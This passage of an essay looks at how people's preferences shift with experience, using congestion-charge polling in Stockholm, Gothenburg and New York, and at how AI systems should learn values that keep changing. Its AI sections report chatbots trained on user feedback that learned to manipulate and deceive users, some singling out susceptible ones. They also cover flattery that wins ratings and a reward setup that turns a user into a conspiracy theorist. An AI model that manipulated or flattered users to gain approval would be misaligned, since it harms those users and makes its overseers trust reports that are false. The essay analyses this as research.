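(The 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support ran about three points higher than in the whole county. The 2011 survey asked what would happen to congestion if the charges ended.)

Beliefs about the charges changed when the trial began, but far too little to explain the rise in support. In 2005, 63% of people who expected large benefits supported the charges, as did 35% of those who expected some. If support within each group had stayed at those levels, the change in beliefs by 2006 would have raised overall support by only 4 or 5 points. Support actually rose by 19. By 2011 beliefs were almost back to where they had been in 2005, so by the same calculation they explain practically none of the 34-point rise in support. Support had grown in every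 group, and had more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who thought the charges had no effect on congestion.

Eliasson also divided respondents by how often they paid, or expected to pay.

| | Support in 2005 | 2006 | 2011 | Large benefits in 2005 | 2006 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No car | 62% | 77% | 83% | 25% | 45% | 31% |
| Car, but never pay | 32% | 53% | 69% | 19% | 32% | 22% |
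| Pay sometimes | 24% | 44% | 63% | 16% | 27% | 21% |
| Pay often | 15% | 30% | 53% | 14% | 15% | 15% |

Frequent payers had the most direct experience of the roads. The share of them who saw large benefits hardly changed, yet their support doubled within months and passed 50% by 2011. In 2006, people without a car changed their beliefs the most, although they had the least opportunity to notice shorter queues while driving.

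This is strong evidence against the idea that people came to support the charges because they learned how well the charges reduced congestion. It doesn't rule out other kinds of learning, since the questions about benefits covered only congestion. A driver might have discovered that it was easy to shop on a different day, and none of these answers would have shown it.

### Changes that people didn't notice

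Most drivers seem to have been unaware of how much they had changed their behaviour. In the spring of 2006, 75% of car owners said that the charges hadn't affected how often they drove across the boundary. Eliasson calculated from all the answers an overall self-reported reduction of 5–10% in car trips. The measured fall in private trips was about 30%, so drivers apparently didn't notice around three-quarters of the reduction.

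The conversion is rough, because respondents could only give answers like "somewhat less". Some of the missing reduction may also come from people who moved house or changed jobs and then chose a route without the charge, which they wouldn't have thought of as driving less. Still, a standard transport model was more accurate than the drivers. It predicted a 16% fall in all traffic during charging hours, using little more than travel times and costs, and the actual fall was 20%.

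People also forgot that they had changed their minds. Between 2005 and 2006, the share of all respondents who intended to vote yes rose from 30% to 49%. In 2006, 29% of respondents were yes-voters who said they had become more positive that year. When the 2007 survey asked about the same period, only 13% remembered becoming more positive, fewer than the 19% needed to account for the new yes-voters alone.

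A company that asks customers after a year whether an agent has changed what they want may therefore hear that nothing has changed, even if their wants have changed. To find out, it would need to have asked them what they wanted before they started using the agent.

### What else could explain the rise

The charges may have been less of a nuisance than people feared. Opponents had predicted overcrowded trains, jams on the ring roads and technical failures, but these problems didn't occur. That would be learning, and it fits the drivers who barely noticed their own adjustments. Eliasson accepts that it played some part but doubts it can explain such a large and lasting rise in every group, including people who never had to adjust.

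Winslott-Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues (2009), in *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial*, attribute more to personal experience. They agree that a better understanding of the concrete effects wasn't the main cause of the change in attitudes. They think people learned what the charges meant for their own well-being, which they couldn't have learned from a leaflet, and that trials may therefore be more useful than information for introducing unpopular policies. They also found that newspapers became more positive at the same time as the public did. People without cars could have picked up the change from the papers, but it is harder to see what they could have learned from paying the charges.

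Status quo bias is a preference for whatever arrangement is already in place. One possible cause is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose a toll costs a driver $4 a day and saves them time worth $3, and that losses count double:

Before the toll: 3 − (2 × 4) = −5, so the driver opposes introducing it.

After the toll: 4 − (2 × 3) = −2, so the driver opposes abolishing it.

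The driver has learned nothing, and the toll still costs more than the time it saves is worth, but a pollster would record a change from opposition to support. With these numbers, anyone whose time savings are worth between $2 and $8 a day would oppose the toll beforehand and defend it afterwards.

Stockholm came close to testing this when it switched the charges off at the end of July 2006, about seven weeks before the referendum. People who voted to keep the charges were therefore voting to bring them back, and a pure preference for current conditions should have made them vote no. But seven weeks is a short time to get used to free roads again. The next of the six surveys came only after the charges had returned in 2007, so the data don't show whether support would have faded over several years without them.

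None of this explains why support fell *before* the trial, when there was nothing yet to experience or get used to. The largest drop, from 47% to 32%, was among car owners who didn't expect to pay. Eliasson's explanation is that people form opinions about unfamiliar subjects by borrowing an attitude from something that seems similar. Supporters presented the charges as an environmental measure, while opponents compared them to a tax and could point to a broken promise. Some car owners who didn't expect to pay may have heard the environmental case as an attack on people with cars.

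The comparison changed again after the referendum. A new centre-right government brought the charges back and set the revenue aside for a motorway bypass, so drivers could see that the policy wasn't directed against them. Eventually every party supported the charges, and the argument moved on to prices and how to spend the money. Eliasson thinks this account fits the evidence best, though he calls parts of it speculative. On this account, attitudes changed because people came to associate the charges with different things, not because they learned more about the charges or simply got used to them.

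### Gothenburg and New York

Gothenburg introduced its own congestion charges in January 2013, and attitudes again improved. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, used postal surveys from before and after to separate the possible causes. They conclude that status quo bias was the main reason and that none of the improvement came from benefits being larger than people had expected. Changes in related attitudes, such as views on taxation or the environment, contributed less.

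Yet in September 2014 about 57% of Gothenburg's voters rejected the congestion charges in a consultative referendum, but the politicians kept them. Opinion had improved, but from such a low level that it still fell short of a majority. Anyone who had assumed that residents would come round would have correctly predicted the improvement but not the referendum result. Gothenburg had less congestion than Stockholm and stronger opposition from the outset, and its politicians wanted the charges largely to help pay for new infrastructure.

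In January 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan at peak hours. Traffic in the zone fell by 11% in the first year, according to the city's transit agency, the MTA. Opinion seems to have followed Stockholm's path at first. Streetsblog NYC's *Poll* (2019) reports that 52% of state residents supported the idea in a Siena College survey that year. By December 2024, just before the launch, support had fallen to 29%, with 51% opposed, according to NY1 (2025). In March 2025, 33% wanted to keep the toll and 40% wanted to eliminate it.

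But Siena had changed its question between December and March. In the new version, printed in Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025), Siena first told voters that Governor Kathy Hochul says the toll is working and that President Trump calls it an unfair tax, then asked whether the toll should remain or be eliminated. Polls of New York City voters show how much this change in wording could affect the answers.

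| Pollster and date | What it asked | For the toll | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March 2018 | Support or oppose | 42% | 52% |
| Siena, December 2024 | Support or oppose | 32% | 56% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2025 | Support or oppose | 41% | 54% |
| Siena, March 2025 | Remain or be eliminated, naming Hochul and Trump | 42% | 35% |

(The 2018 figures come from Streetsblog NYC's *New Yorkers' Opinion of Congestion Pricing* (2018), the Siena figures from Streetsblog NYC (2025), and the remaining ones from Quinnipiac University (2025).)

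In March 2025, the city's voters opposed the toll by 13 points in the Quinnipiac poll and wanted to keep it by 7 points in the Siena poll. Some of them may have been expressing their view of Trump rather than the toll, since 65% disapproved of his performance in the Quinnipiac poll. The word "remain" in Siena's question also presents the toll as the status quo, so a person biased toward the status quo could oppose the toll in the first poll and support keeping it in the second.

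The polls that kept the same wording show no clear trend. Siena asked its new question statewide three times, and found 33% for the toll and 40% against in March, 39% for and 41% against in May, and 37% for and 44% against in June. The gap was seven points in both March and June. Fewer people lacked a firm view by June, but those who had formed one divided evenly. The two Quinnipiac polls of the city also had nearly identical results, although they were taken seven years apart.

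Many New Yorkers had noticed an effect by then. In *Six in 10 Voters Say Trump Should Keep Congestion Pricing*, a Morning Consult poll published in February 2025 by the business group Partnership for New York City, 47% agreed that the toll had reduced traffic and 24% disagreed. If the other polls are right, seeing the benefit did not quickly turn opponents into supporters. This is almost the reverse of Stockholm, where support grew much faster than belief in the benefits.

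Party loyalty makes later changes hard to interpret. Trotter (2026) describes in *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* how Hochul paused the toll, revived it at a lower price and became its most visible champion after Trump attacked it. In Siena's June poll, Democrats wanted to keep the toll by 51% to 30%, while three-quarters of Republicans wanted it gone. Colon (2026) reports in *Election Recap* that Hochul won re-election in November 2026 and several opponents of the toll lost. But people had plenty of other reasons for their votes.

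### When the system changes the person

Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to introduce an unpopular policy because voters will like it later. He quotes the transport researcher Karin Brundell-Freij, who worries that planners could treat malleable preferences as permission to mould them. A city can try this only occasionally and under press scrutiny, but an AI system that learns from its users' approval could mould their preferences every day without anyone intending it.

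Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any requests for unhealthy food. When she later tells it to ignore this and order fast food, it isn't obvious which instruction it should follow. Worse, if its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. She would then be truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

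Most AI training assumes a single fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead write the reward function as R_θ, where θ stands for everything in a person's mind that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change both the outside world and θ. To compare two courses of action, the designer adds up the rewards from each over time, but must first choose which θ to use to calculate them.

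In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob scores this −100, and the converted Bob scores it +100. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0.

| Times the system shows them | Bob scores each one as it happens | The original Bob scores them all | The converted Bob scores them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
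| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

From the third step on, scoring each moment by Bob's feelings at that moment rewards the system for converting him. Systems that recommend videos or posts use similar scoring when they maximise clicks. Judging every moment by Bob's final feelings is worse, because one step is then enough for the system to be rewarded for converting him. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a response after reading it. A chatbot can earn a good rating by being helpful, but also by flattering the reader or hiding a mistake.

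In this table, the original Bob gives the answer most people would want. But if the system had first learned Bob's preferences after he became a conspiracy theorist, it would work to keep him one, and it would try to convert him back if he later changed his mind on his own. Retraining it on his current views might not help, because by then he would ask it to continue.

Relying on someone's earlier preferences can also harm them, even if they were never manipulated. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he became one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every day of it −10.

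Philosophers who write about changing selves also have to choose between earlier and later standards, but the designer of a system has an extra difficulty, because any standard the designer chooses gives the system a reason to produce some kinds of people and not others. Carroll and colleagues examined eight possible rules and found a serious fault in each. One rule scores outcomes by the preferences people would have developed without the system. This lets people grow, but it gives the system no credit for helping them grow further, and a system that follows it can still push the would-be poet into a life he hates.

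Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead has no reason to spend months changing someone's tastes, but it will serve clickbait because it counts the click and not the disappointment that follows. Planning further ahead makes slow persuasion worthwhile. If changing a customer's habits loses 30 points of satisfaction at first and then gains 1 point a week, a system that plans for ten weeks will leave those habits alone, while one that plans for a year will change them.

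The most cautious of the eight rules allows the system to act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing:

EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

EU_θ is the total reward that this version of the person would expect. A shopping agent could correct a duplicate order under this rule, since presumably no version of the customer wants to pay twice. With Bob, though, the system can do nothing. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers will have to either accept this much caution or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

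Their model can't be used to make that decision, because θ combines what people believe with what they want. A customer who has learned how rarely the agent makes mistakes and a customer whom the agent has gradually worn down could have the same scores. Carroll and colleagues make the related point that telling a different story about the same mathematics can make the same influence seem desirable. Whether a change was legitimate depends on how it came about, which the scores don't show.

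### Evidence from trained systems

The examples of Bob and the poet are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows how people's preferences would change. Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether real language models would learn to influence people in this way. They trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy and booking travel. The chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, a chatbot could learn to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

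The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often this happens to people, but it does show why average satisfaction is a poor safeguard. If an agent manipulates 2% of customers into giving it full marks and serves the other 98% well, the average looks excellent.

In a milder case outside the laboratory, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 that had made it excessively flattering. The company concluded that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened its existing protection against flattery.

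A company that wanted to know why its customers had come to like a shopping agent could randomly divide new customers into three groups. One would get no agent for now, another an agent that the company keeps training on customer approval, and the third an agent without that training. At the start and again after six months, everyone would say how much of their shopping they wanted to delegate and answer factual questions about how often such agents make mistakes and what they cost.

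If approval rose only among customers who had learned that mistakes were rare, learning would be the more likely explanation. If it rose equally with both agents while factual beliefs stayed the same, customers would probably have adapted, or learned something about themselves that the questions didn't cover. If it rose much more with the agent trained on approval, even though that agent made as many mistakes and cost as much as the other, the company should read the conversations to find out what the agent had been telling customers.

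The company could then pause both agents for two months and ask again. Customers who had only got used to delegating should become less attached to it, though some might want the agent back because they had lost the habit of planning meals.

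## Extending known values to an unfamiliar domain

Trials and follow-up surveys need people who have lived with a technology for a while. Before such people exist, an observer can still ask what the technology would affect. Someone who has never worn AI glasses has probably had decades to find out how much they care about privacy, friendship and a good memory, and those views may settle many questions about how the glasses should behave.

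### Ends and means

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney built a method around this idea in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992). He separates ends, which people want for their own sake, from means, which people want for what they lead to. To find the ends, an interviewer keeps asking why something matters until the person can only answer that it just does. A person who wants the glasses to ask before recording may explain that they don't want to film people who would object. If they are asked why and can say only that it would be unfair to those people, then fairness is the end and asking first is a means to it.

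Inexperience affects people's judgments about means much more than their judgments about ends. To judge whether a setting on AI glasses protects bystanders, someone has to know what the setting does, which an engineer can find out. The wearer can say how much fairness matters without knowing this. Participants in the forum on AI glasses seem to have reasoned this way when they raised consent and data leaks. In the Texas energy polls, people's values changed less than their choices between energy sources.

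Suppose a wearer names four goals and gives each a weight. People who know the product then score two settings on each goal, from 0 for the worst outcome they think possible to 100 for the best.

| End | Weight | Record automatically | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering moments that matter | 30% | 90 | 60 |
| Being fair to people nearby | 40% | 20 | 70 |
| Keeping their own data safe | 20% | 40 | 60 |
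| Not being interrupted | 10% | 90 | 30 |
| Weighted total | | 52 | 61 |

Asking first wins by 9 points, and the wearer hasn't had to imagine a life with the glasses.

The weights only make sense together with the ranges. Here, going from 0 to 100 on fairness matters a third more to the wearer than going from 0 to 100 on memory. Keeney warned that people often state weights without thinking about the ranges. Someone who chose these weights with phone cameras in mind should choose them again for glasses that can film all day, because the worst outcome for bystanders is worse with the glasses.

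Now suppose that friends talk less freely around someone whose glasses might be recording. The wearer left this off the list because no camera they had owned made much difference to it. If every request to record reminds the whole table of the camera, asking first might score 20 for relaxed conversation and automatic recording 60. Let the new end take a share *w* of the total weight, with the other weights shrinking in proportion. Asking first then leads by:

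9 × (1 − w) − 40 × w

Automatic recording is better once *w* exceeds about 18%. But perhaps friends can relax only if they know that nothing records unless someone asks. The two scores would then swap, and asking first would be better at any weight.

The wearer has presumably always valued relaxed conversation, but has never had to trade it against a better memory, because nothing they owned made them choose. Similarly, the people in the noise experiments could rank the noise against other annoyances but had no settled price for it. An observer who knows someone's ends can therefore tell which effects to look for, and often whether each one counts for or against an option, but can less reliably tell how much one end is worth in terms of another.

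### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Leaving a goal off the list gives it a weight of zero, even though nobody decided that it was worth nothing. Designers of AI systems make the same mistake when they write reward functions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She considers only dirt and grass, but the robot later comes to a field of lava. Her reward function contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in.

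Inverse reward design treats what Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, not as a definition of it:

1. Alice writes a reward function, called the proxy, with certain training environments in mind.
2. The robot assumes that she chose the proxy because it leads to behaviour she would like in those environments.
3. The robot considers many candidates for her true reward function, and works out how likely she would have been to write this proxy if each one were true.
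4. Candidates that differ only over lava all fit equally well, since the training environments had none. The robot therefore stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.
5. The robot looks for a route that does well even under the worst of the plausible candidates, and so drives around the lava.

The third step uses the Boltzmann formula again, with the proxy as the thing Alice chooses:

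P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

This makes the competence assumption much narrower. The robot assumes only that Alice is good at writing rewards for the environments she was thinking about.

A shopping agent could use the same reasoning. Suppose a customer who has ordinary supermarkets in mind tells it to keep the groceries cheap, and a shop then offers $8 off in return for passing the household's purchase records to an insurer. The agent judges it equally likely that sharing the records would be as bad for the customer as losing $0, $3 or $15.

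| How the agent decides | Value of accepting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the instruction literally | +$8 | Accepts |
| Averages over the three possibilities | +$2 | Accepts |
| Plans for the worst possibility | −$7 | Declines, or asks |

Averaging isn't enough because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent that maximises the average acts as if it were certain of the average.

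The tests of the method used simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the ground after training. The robot reliably avoided lava when it could recognise it as a separate type of ground. It also did well without a lava detector, working from 50 raw measurements of each square. It did worse when its software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because that step could label lava as a target before the robot accounted for any uncertainty. A company that forces every new situation into its existing product categories might miss warning signs in the same way.

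The same caution that makes a robot avoid unfamiliar lava will also make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Most of the possible benefits of a new technology are as unfamiliar as the harms, so an agent that always plans for the worst will tend to keep things as they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that designers make random errors. A designer who swapped two settings would still mislead the system, and the experiments did not include human designers, who might make such a mistake.

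An agent can avoid missing the gold by asking. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system asks the designer to compare reward functions, picking the comparisons from which it expects to learn most. This did substantially better than the original method in test environments. Alice could answer a question about lava immediately, because she already knows what lava does to robots. But the customer may never have thought about insurers and grocery records, in which case the answer could depend on how the agent words the question.

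### Features the model leaves out

A system can be uncertain about lava only if some of its candidate reward functions can penalise it. If none can, the system will attribute the person's behaviour to something else.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, found that more data can worsen a method's performance when its list of features is incomplete. They simulated 500 people teaching a robot arm to move around a table. Each person cared to a different degree about the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each demonstrated one movement and then answered ten questions about which of two movements they preferred. An existing method called DemPref, which estimates a weight for every feature on a fixed list, did best when the list was complete. With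 one feature missing, its performance declined as the answers came in, because it used every answer to estimate the weights of the other two.

The same thing could happen with AI glasses. Suppose a wearer likes detailed recordings but doesn't want to film strangers, and the detailed setting has filmed more strangers everywhere they have been so far. They choose the sparse setting three times. Using the same numbers as for the shopping agent, an observer whose model includes only the level of detail becomes 99.75% sure that the wearer dislikes detailed recordings. When the wearer then goes hiking alone, the glasses record almost nothing, even though there are no strangers to film.

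Mehta and Losey's own method doesn't use a list of features. It trains a neural network to score movements directly, so that whatever the person did or chose scores higher than the alternatives. This method performed better than DemPref when DemPref's list was missing a feature, and worse when the list was complete. A designer therefore has to judge how complete the list is, which is hardest to do for a new technology. The network is also limited to what the system records. If the glasses don't register whether strangers are present, the network can't learn that the wearer cares about them.

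*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a milder problem, in which the robot's list of features includes the relevant one but the person has taught the robot little about it. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop and pay little attention to how close it passes to people. The method uses variation in the demonstrations to detect neglected features, and a language model to set aside irrelevant ones. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its inferences about the neglected ones, and shows the person pairs of movements, asking which of the two they prefer. Because the robot is now uncertain mainly about the neglected features, it learns most from pairs in which the movements differ on those features. It can also tell the person what to focus on.

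In simulations, starting from this corrected view improved the robot's results by 13% on average after five questions, compared with the standard way of choosing questions. In a study with 12 people, the corrected view and the explanations each helped, and helped more together. But the researchers had told participants which four features to care about and shown them examples of good movements. This let the researchers check the robot's answer against a known one, but it also meant that no participant was working out what they wanted. Outside the laboratory, a person who cares about a feature but forgot it may give much the same demonstrations as a person who has no view on it.

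The explanations also had a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's results peaked after a few focused questions and then declined, because answers about a single feature don't show how to balance it against the rest. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the feature over the others, while another liked doing the balancing themselves. The wearer who has just noticed that friends talk less freely has the same problem, since they know that open conversation matters but not how much memory to give up for it.

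Merker and colleagues assume that someone supplies the list of candidate features. A language model can suggest some, but it will draw mostly on what people have already written, which may not yet include the effect that turns out to matter.

### When a concept stops fitting

Even a complete list can fail if one of its words loses its clear meaning. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, and whose model represents temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so it is no longer clear what its goal requires.

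He proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and scoring it by the old goal. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program searches for the translation that makes the two models' predictions match most closely, both about the effects of moving and about what the agent will see.

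| New square | Best match in the old corridor | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

(The last column applies the same translation to a goal that is not in the original example.)

The agent can keep its original goal because it can recognise the right-hand end of both corridors. A goal tied to the second square becomes partly ambiguous, since the new middle square matches it only half the time. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it isn't practical for large models. He suggests researchers study how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

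Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman call the general problem "model splintering", which happens when concepts that work in one model of the world break down in another. A value that depends on such a concept splinters too, and "value extrapolation" is their term for the task of carrying it over to the new model. They note that most descriptive labels stand for features that usually occur together. A label such as privacy therefore breaks down when those features separate.

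| Situation | Another person listens in | A record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Two friends talk alone | No | No |
| A stranger overhears them in a café | Yes | No |
| One friend's glasses store a transcript that nobody reads | No | Yes |

Before recording devices were everywhere, people who wanted a private conversation mostly wanted it to be neither overheard nor recorded, and they seldom had to say which mattered more. Now a conversation can be transcribed with no one listening. This may not trouble someone who minds being overheard, but someone who fears that their words will be used against them later may find it worse than a stranger overhearing. Machine-written proofs similarly separate certainty from understanding. At least one person used to understand each proof, but a computer can now check a proof that no mathematician has followed, so a department that values proofs has to decide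 how much it valued them for certainty and how much for understanding.

Keeney's method of repeatedly asking "why?" can help here because it may show that a person wanted privacy for only one reason. If they had several reasons that always went together, their past choices can't show how much each one mattered. A cautious system can at least notice when those reasons no longer go together. In another of the experiments on inverse reward design, two sensors agreed about every square in training but later disagreed about some, and the robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. Similarly, glasses could treat a conversation as private if any of the old reasons would make it private. This would protect people while they think, but it wouldn't show which extension of the concept they would choose.

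### What better-informed people would want

Philosophers have tried to answer this kind of question by defining a person's good as what they would want if they knew everything relevant. The simplest version fails because a fully informed person has different needs. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. Looking up the showing times is good for that person, but their fully informed version already knows the times and has no wish to look. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by defining a person's good as what a fully informed and rational version of them would want the actual person to want.

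*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed something similar as the goal for an extremely powerful AI. In its simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his request without helping him. The customer who swapped the shopping agent's settings is in the same position. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this reasoning to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and would act where those wishes agree.

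Yudkowsky says the result becomes less trustworthy the further it gets from what people want now. The obstacles he considers include "distance" (how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today), "spread" (how unpredictable the result is) and "muddle" (how far the person's wishes contradict each other). Correcting the swapped settings involves very little distance, because the customer would agree in seconds. Predicting what the same customer would want after ten years with an agent involves much more distance, and probably a lot of spread.

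He therefore wants the AI to be much slower to act on a distant "yes" than on a distant "no". If people's far-future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons that nobody today can follow, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should perhaps stop people destroying the cheesecakes they have. He sets a stricter limit for people helping each other, who shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. By that standard, a company could correct a customer's misunderstanding but not overrule a customer who had heard the explanation and still disagreed.

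In 1994, the philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to ideal advisers, which crazy88 and the co-author apply to Yudkowsky's proposal. The first is that a person has many possible informed versions, and they may disagree. For example, a version who has worn AI glasses for a month might recommend them, while a version who has worn them for ten years might warn against them. Two more objections start from the claim that some lives can be judged only by living them, which L. A. Paul also defends in her work on transformative experience. An adviser would have to live each life in turn, forgetting the others so that they didn't affect the experience. When all the memories came back, the adviser might no longer judge each life as it had felt at the time, or might go mad. Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to a perfect state might conclude that the limited person they were advising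 would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati's 1995 objection is about the adviser's authority. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. Full information could change someone so much that the actual person would have no reason to accept the judgement of their fully informed self. A wearer may reasonably ask why they should listen to an adviser who has experienced many other lives and lost interest in the wearer's friends.

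In reply, crazy88 and the co-author argue that an AI doesn't need a perfect definition of a person's good, only a method that gets reasonably close. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, each developing along a different path, and letting them vote and bargain like members of a parliament. The versions could then reach a decision despite disagreeing, and no single version would have to live every life. The proposal doesn't clearly answer the last of Sobel's objections. Someone also has to choose the members, and if most paths led to madness, a random selection would produce a parliament of mostly mad members. A more basic difficulty with a new technology is that, to simulate a wearer after ten years, the AI would have to know what ten years with the glasses does to people, and nobody has that evidence.

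In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes three kinds of preferences: those people happen to have, those they could form with accurate information and careful judgement, and those they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. He accepts that the criticisms cast doubt on the first and third kinds, but argues that they don't defeat the second. How much information the second kind requires can vary with the person and the choice.

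This version suits new technologies better because researchers can try to produce it, for example with a briefing. But someone has to decide when a person is informed enough, and critics argue that nobody can do this without making value judgements of their own. Knowing the prices, error rates and settings might be enough for a shopping agent, but a person wearing the glasses could know every technical fact and still not know what matters most to them.

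### Delegates and predictions

Language models can already roughly imitate a person, although nobody can consult that person's ideal adviser. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It periodically looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. It then writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the proposals for a shared statement. Users can also have the agent interview them about a particular topic first.

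Agents that worked from their notes produced opinions that were more alike than those produced after a topic interview. The average similarity between opinions in the same debate was 0.745 with notes and 0.649 after an interview, on a measure where identical texts score 1. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive, and neither did having users run their own agents, presumably on a wider range of models. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the model's usual view of a topic rather than what it knows about the user.

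That would be a serious fault in a delegate for unfamiliar subjects, which the notes cover least. But the evidence is suggestive at best. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the agents' opinions may have been similar because their users really agreed. Nobody compared the agents' opinions with what the users would have written.

Users could check for themselves, because the website lets them edit or withdraw anything their agent has written and emails them each week about an action that may need review. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 revised one. Users may not know about most of the debates their agent joins, so the lack of revisions doesn't show that the other 83 were satisfied. When someone makes a correction, Low and colleagues can't tell whether the agent had misrepresented the user or the user had changed their mind. The correction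 also doesn't change the agent's earlier opinions in similar debates.

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model answer a long-running social survey as each of them would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. But the survey mostly covers long-debated subjects, on which a model has plenty of text to learn from and people have had years to form a view.

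A larger test in 2025 had weaker results. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of survey participants from hundreds of their earlier answers, then ran 19 new studies with both the people and the twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's averaged about 0.2, so a twin's answer typically accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. Detailed personal data made the twins somewhat better at predicting who would score higher than whom, but barely improved their predictions of a particular person's exact answer.

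Better models may well close some of this gap. But even a perfect prediction of someone's survey answer would reproduce any flaws in that answer, including any influence from a suggested spending limit.

In a more useful test, each participant's delegate would read the participant's first answers before a deliberative poll or a three-month trial and predict the final ones. The researchers would then compare these predictions with a baseline that assumes everyone's answers move by the average amount. If the delegates did no better than the baseline, they would add nothing to what the group average already shows about how a particular person's view will change.

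## Deciding while preferences are still forming

Nobody can yet reliably predict what a particular person will want after a year with a new technology, so people, companies and governments often have to decide without knowing. Sometimes they can make a choice that they can change later. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until they know more.

### What a trial is worth

Economists developed the idea for decisions about nature. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that a developer could build on but never restore. A government that preserves a wilderness this year can still allow building next year, but it can't reverse a decision to build. If people may learn in the meantime how much the wilderness is worth to them, preserving it has an extra value that a comparison of average benefits leaves out. This holds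 even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks. Many economists call this quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, a step that is hard to reverse, and a chance to learn more before taking that step.

With a new technology, people may be learning about their own preferences. Suppose that the customers of a small supermarket own it together, and are voting on whether to close the shop floor and take orders only from AI agents. They think there is a 60% chance that they would enjoy the free time, which would be worth +10 to them, and a 40% chance that they would miss choosing their food, which would be worth −12. Reopening the shop floor later would cost too much. Closing it now is worth, on average:

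0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−12) = 1.2

They could instead put the shelves in storage for three months and vote afterwards. The trial costs 0.5, and the benefits are worth only 0.9 times as much because they start later. If the trial shows the members for certain which outcome they would get, they will close the shop floor only if they like it:

0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) − 0.5 = 4.9

If they waited three months and learned nothing, closing would be worth 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08. With what they learn from the trial, it is worth 5.4 before subtracting the trial's cost. The information is therefore worth 4.32, all of it from avoiding the bad outcome.

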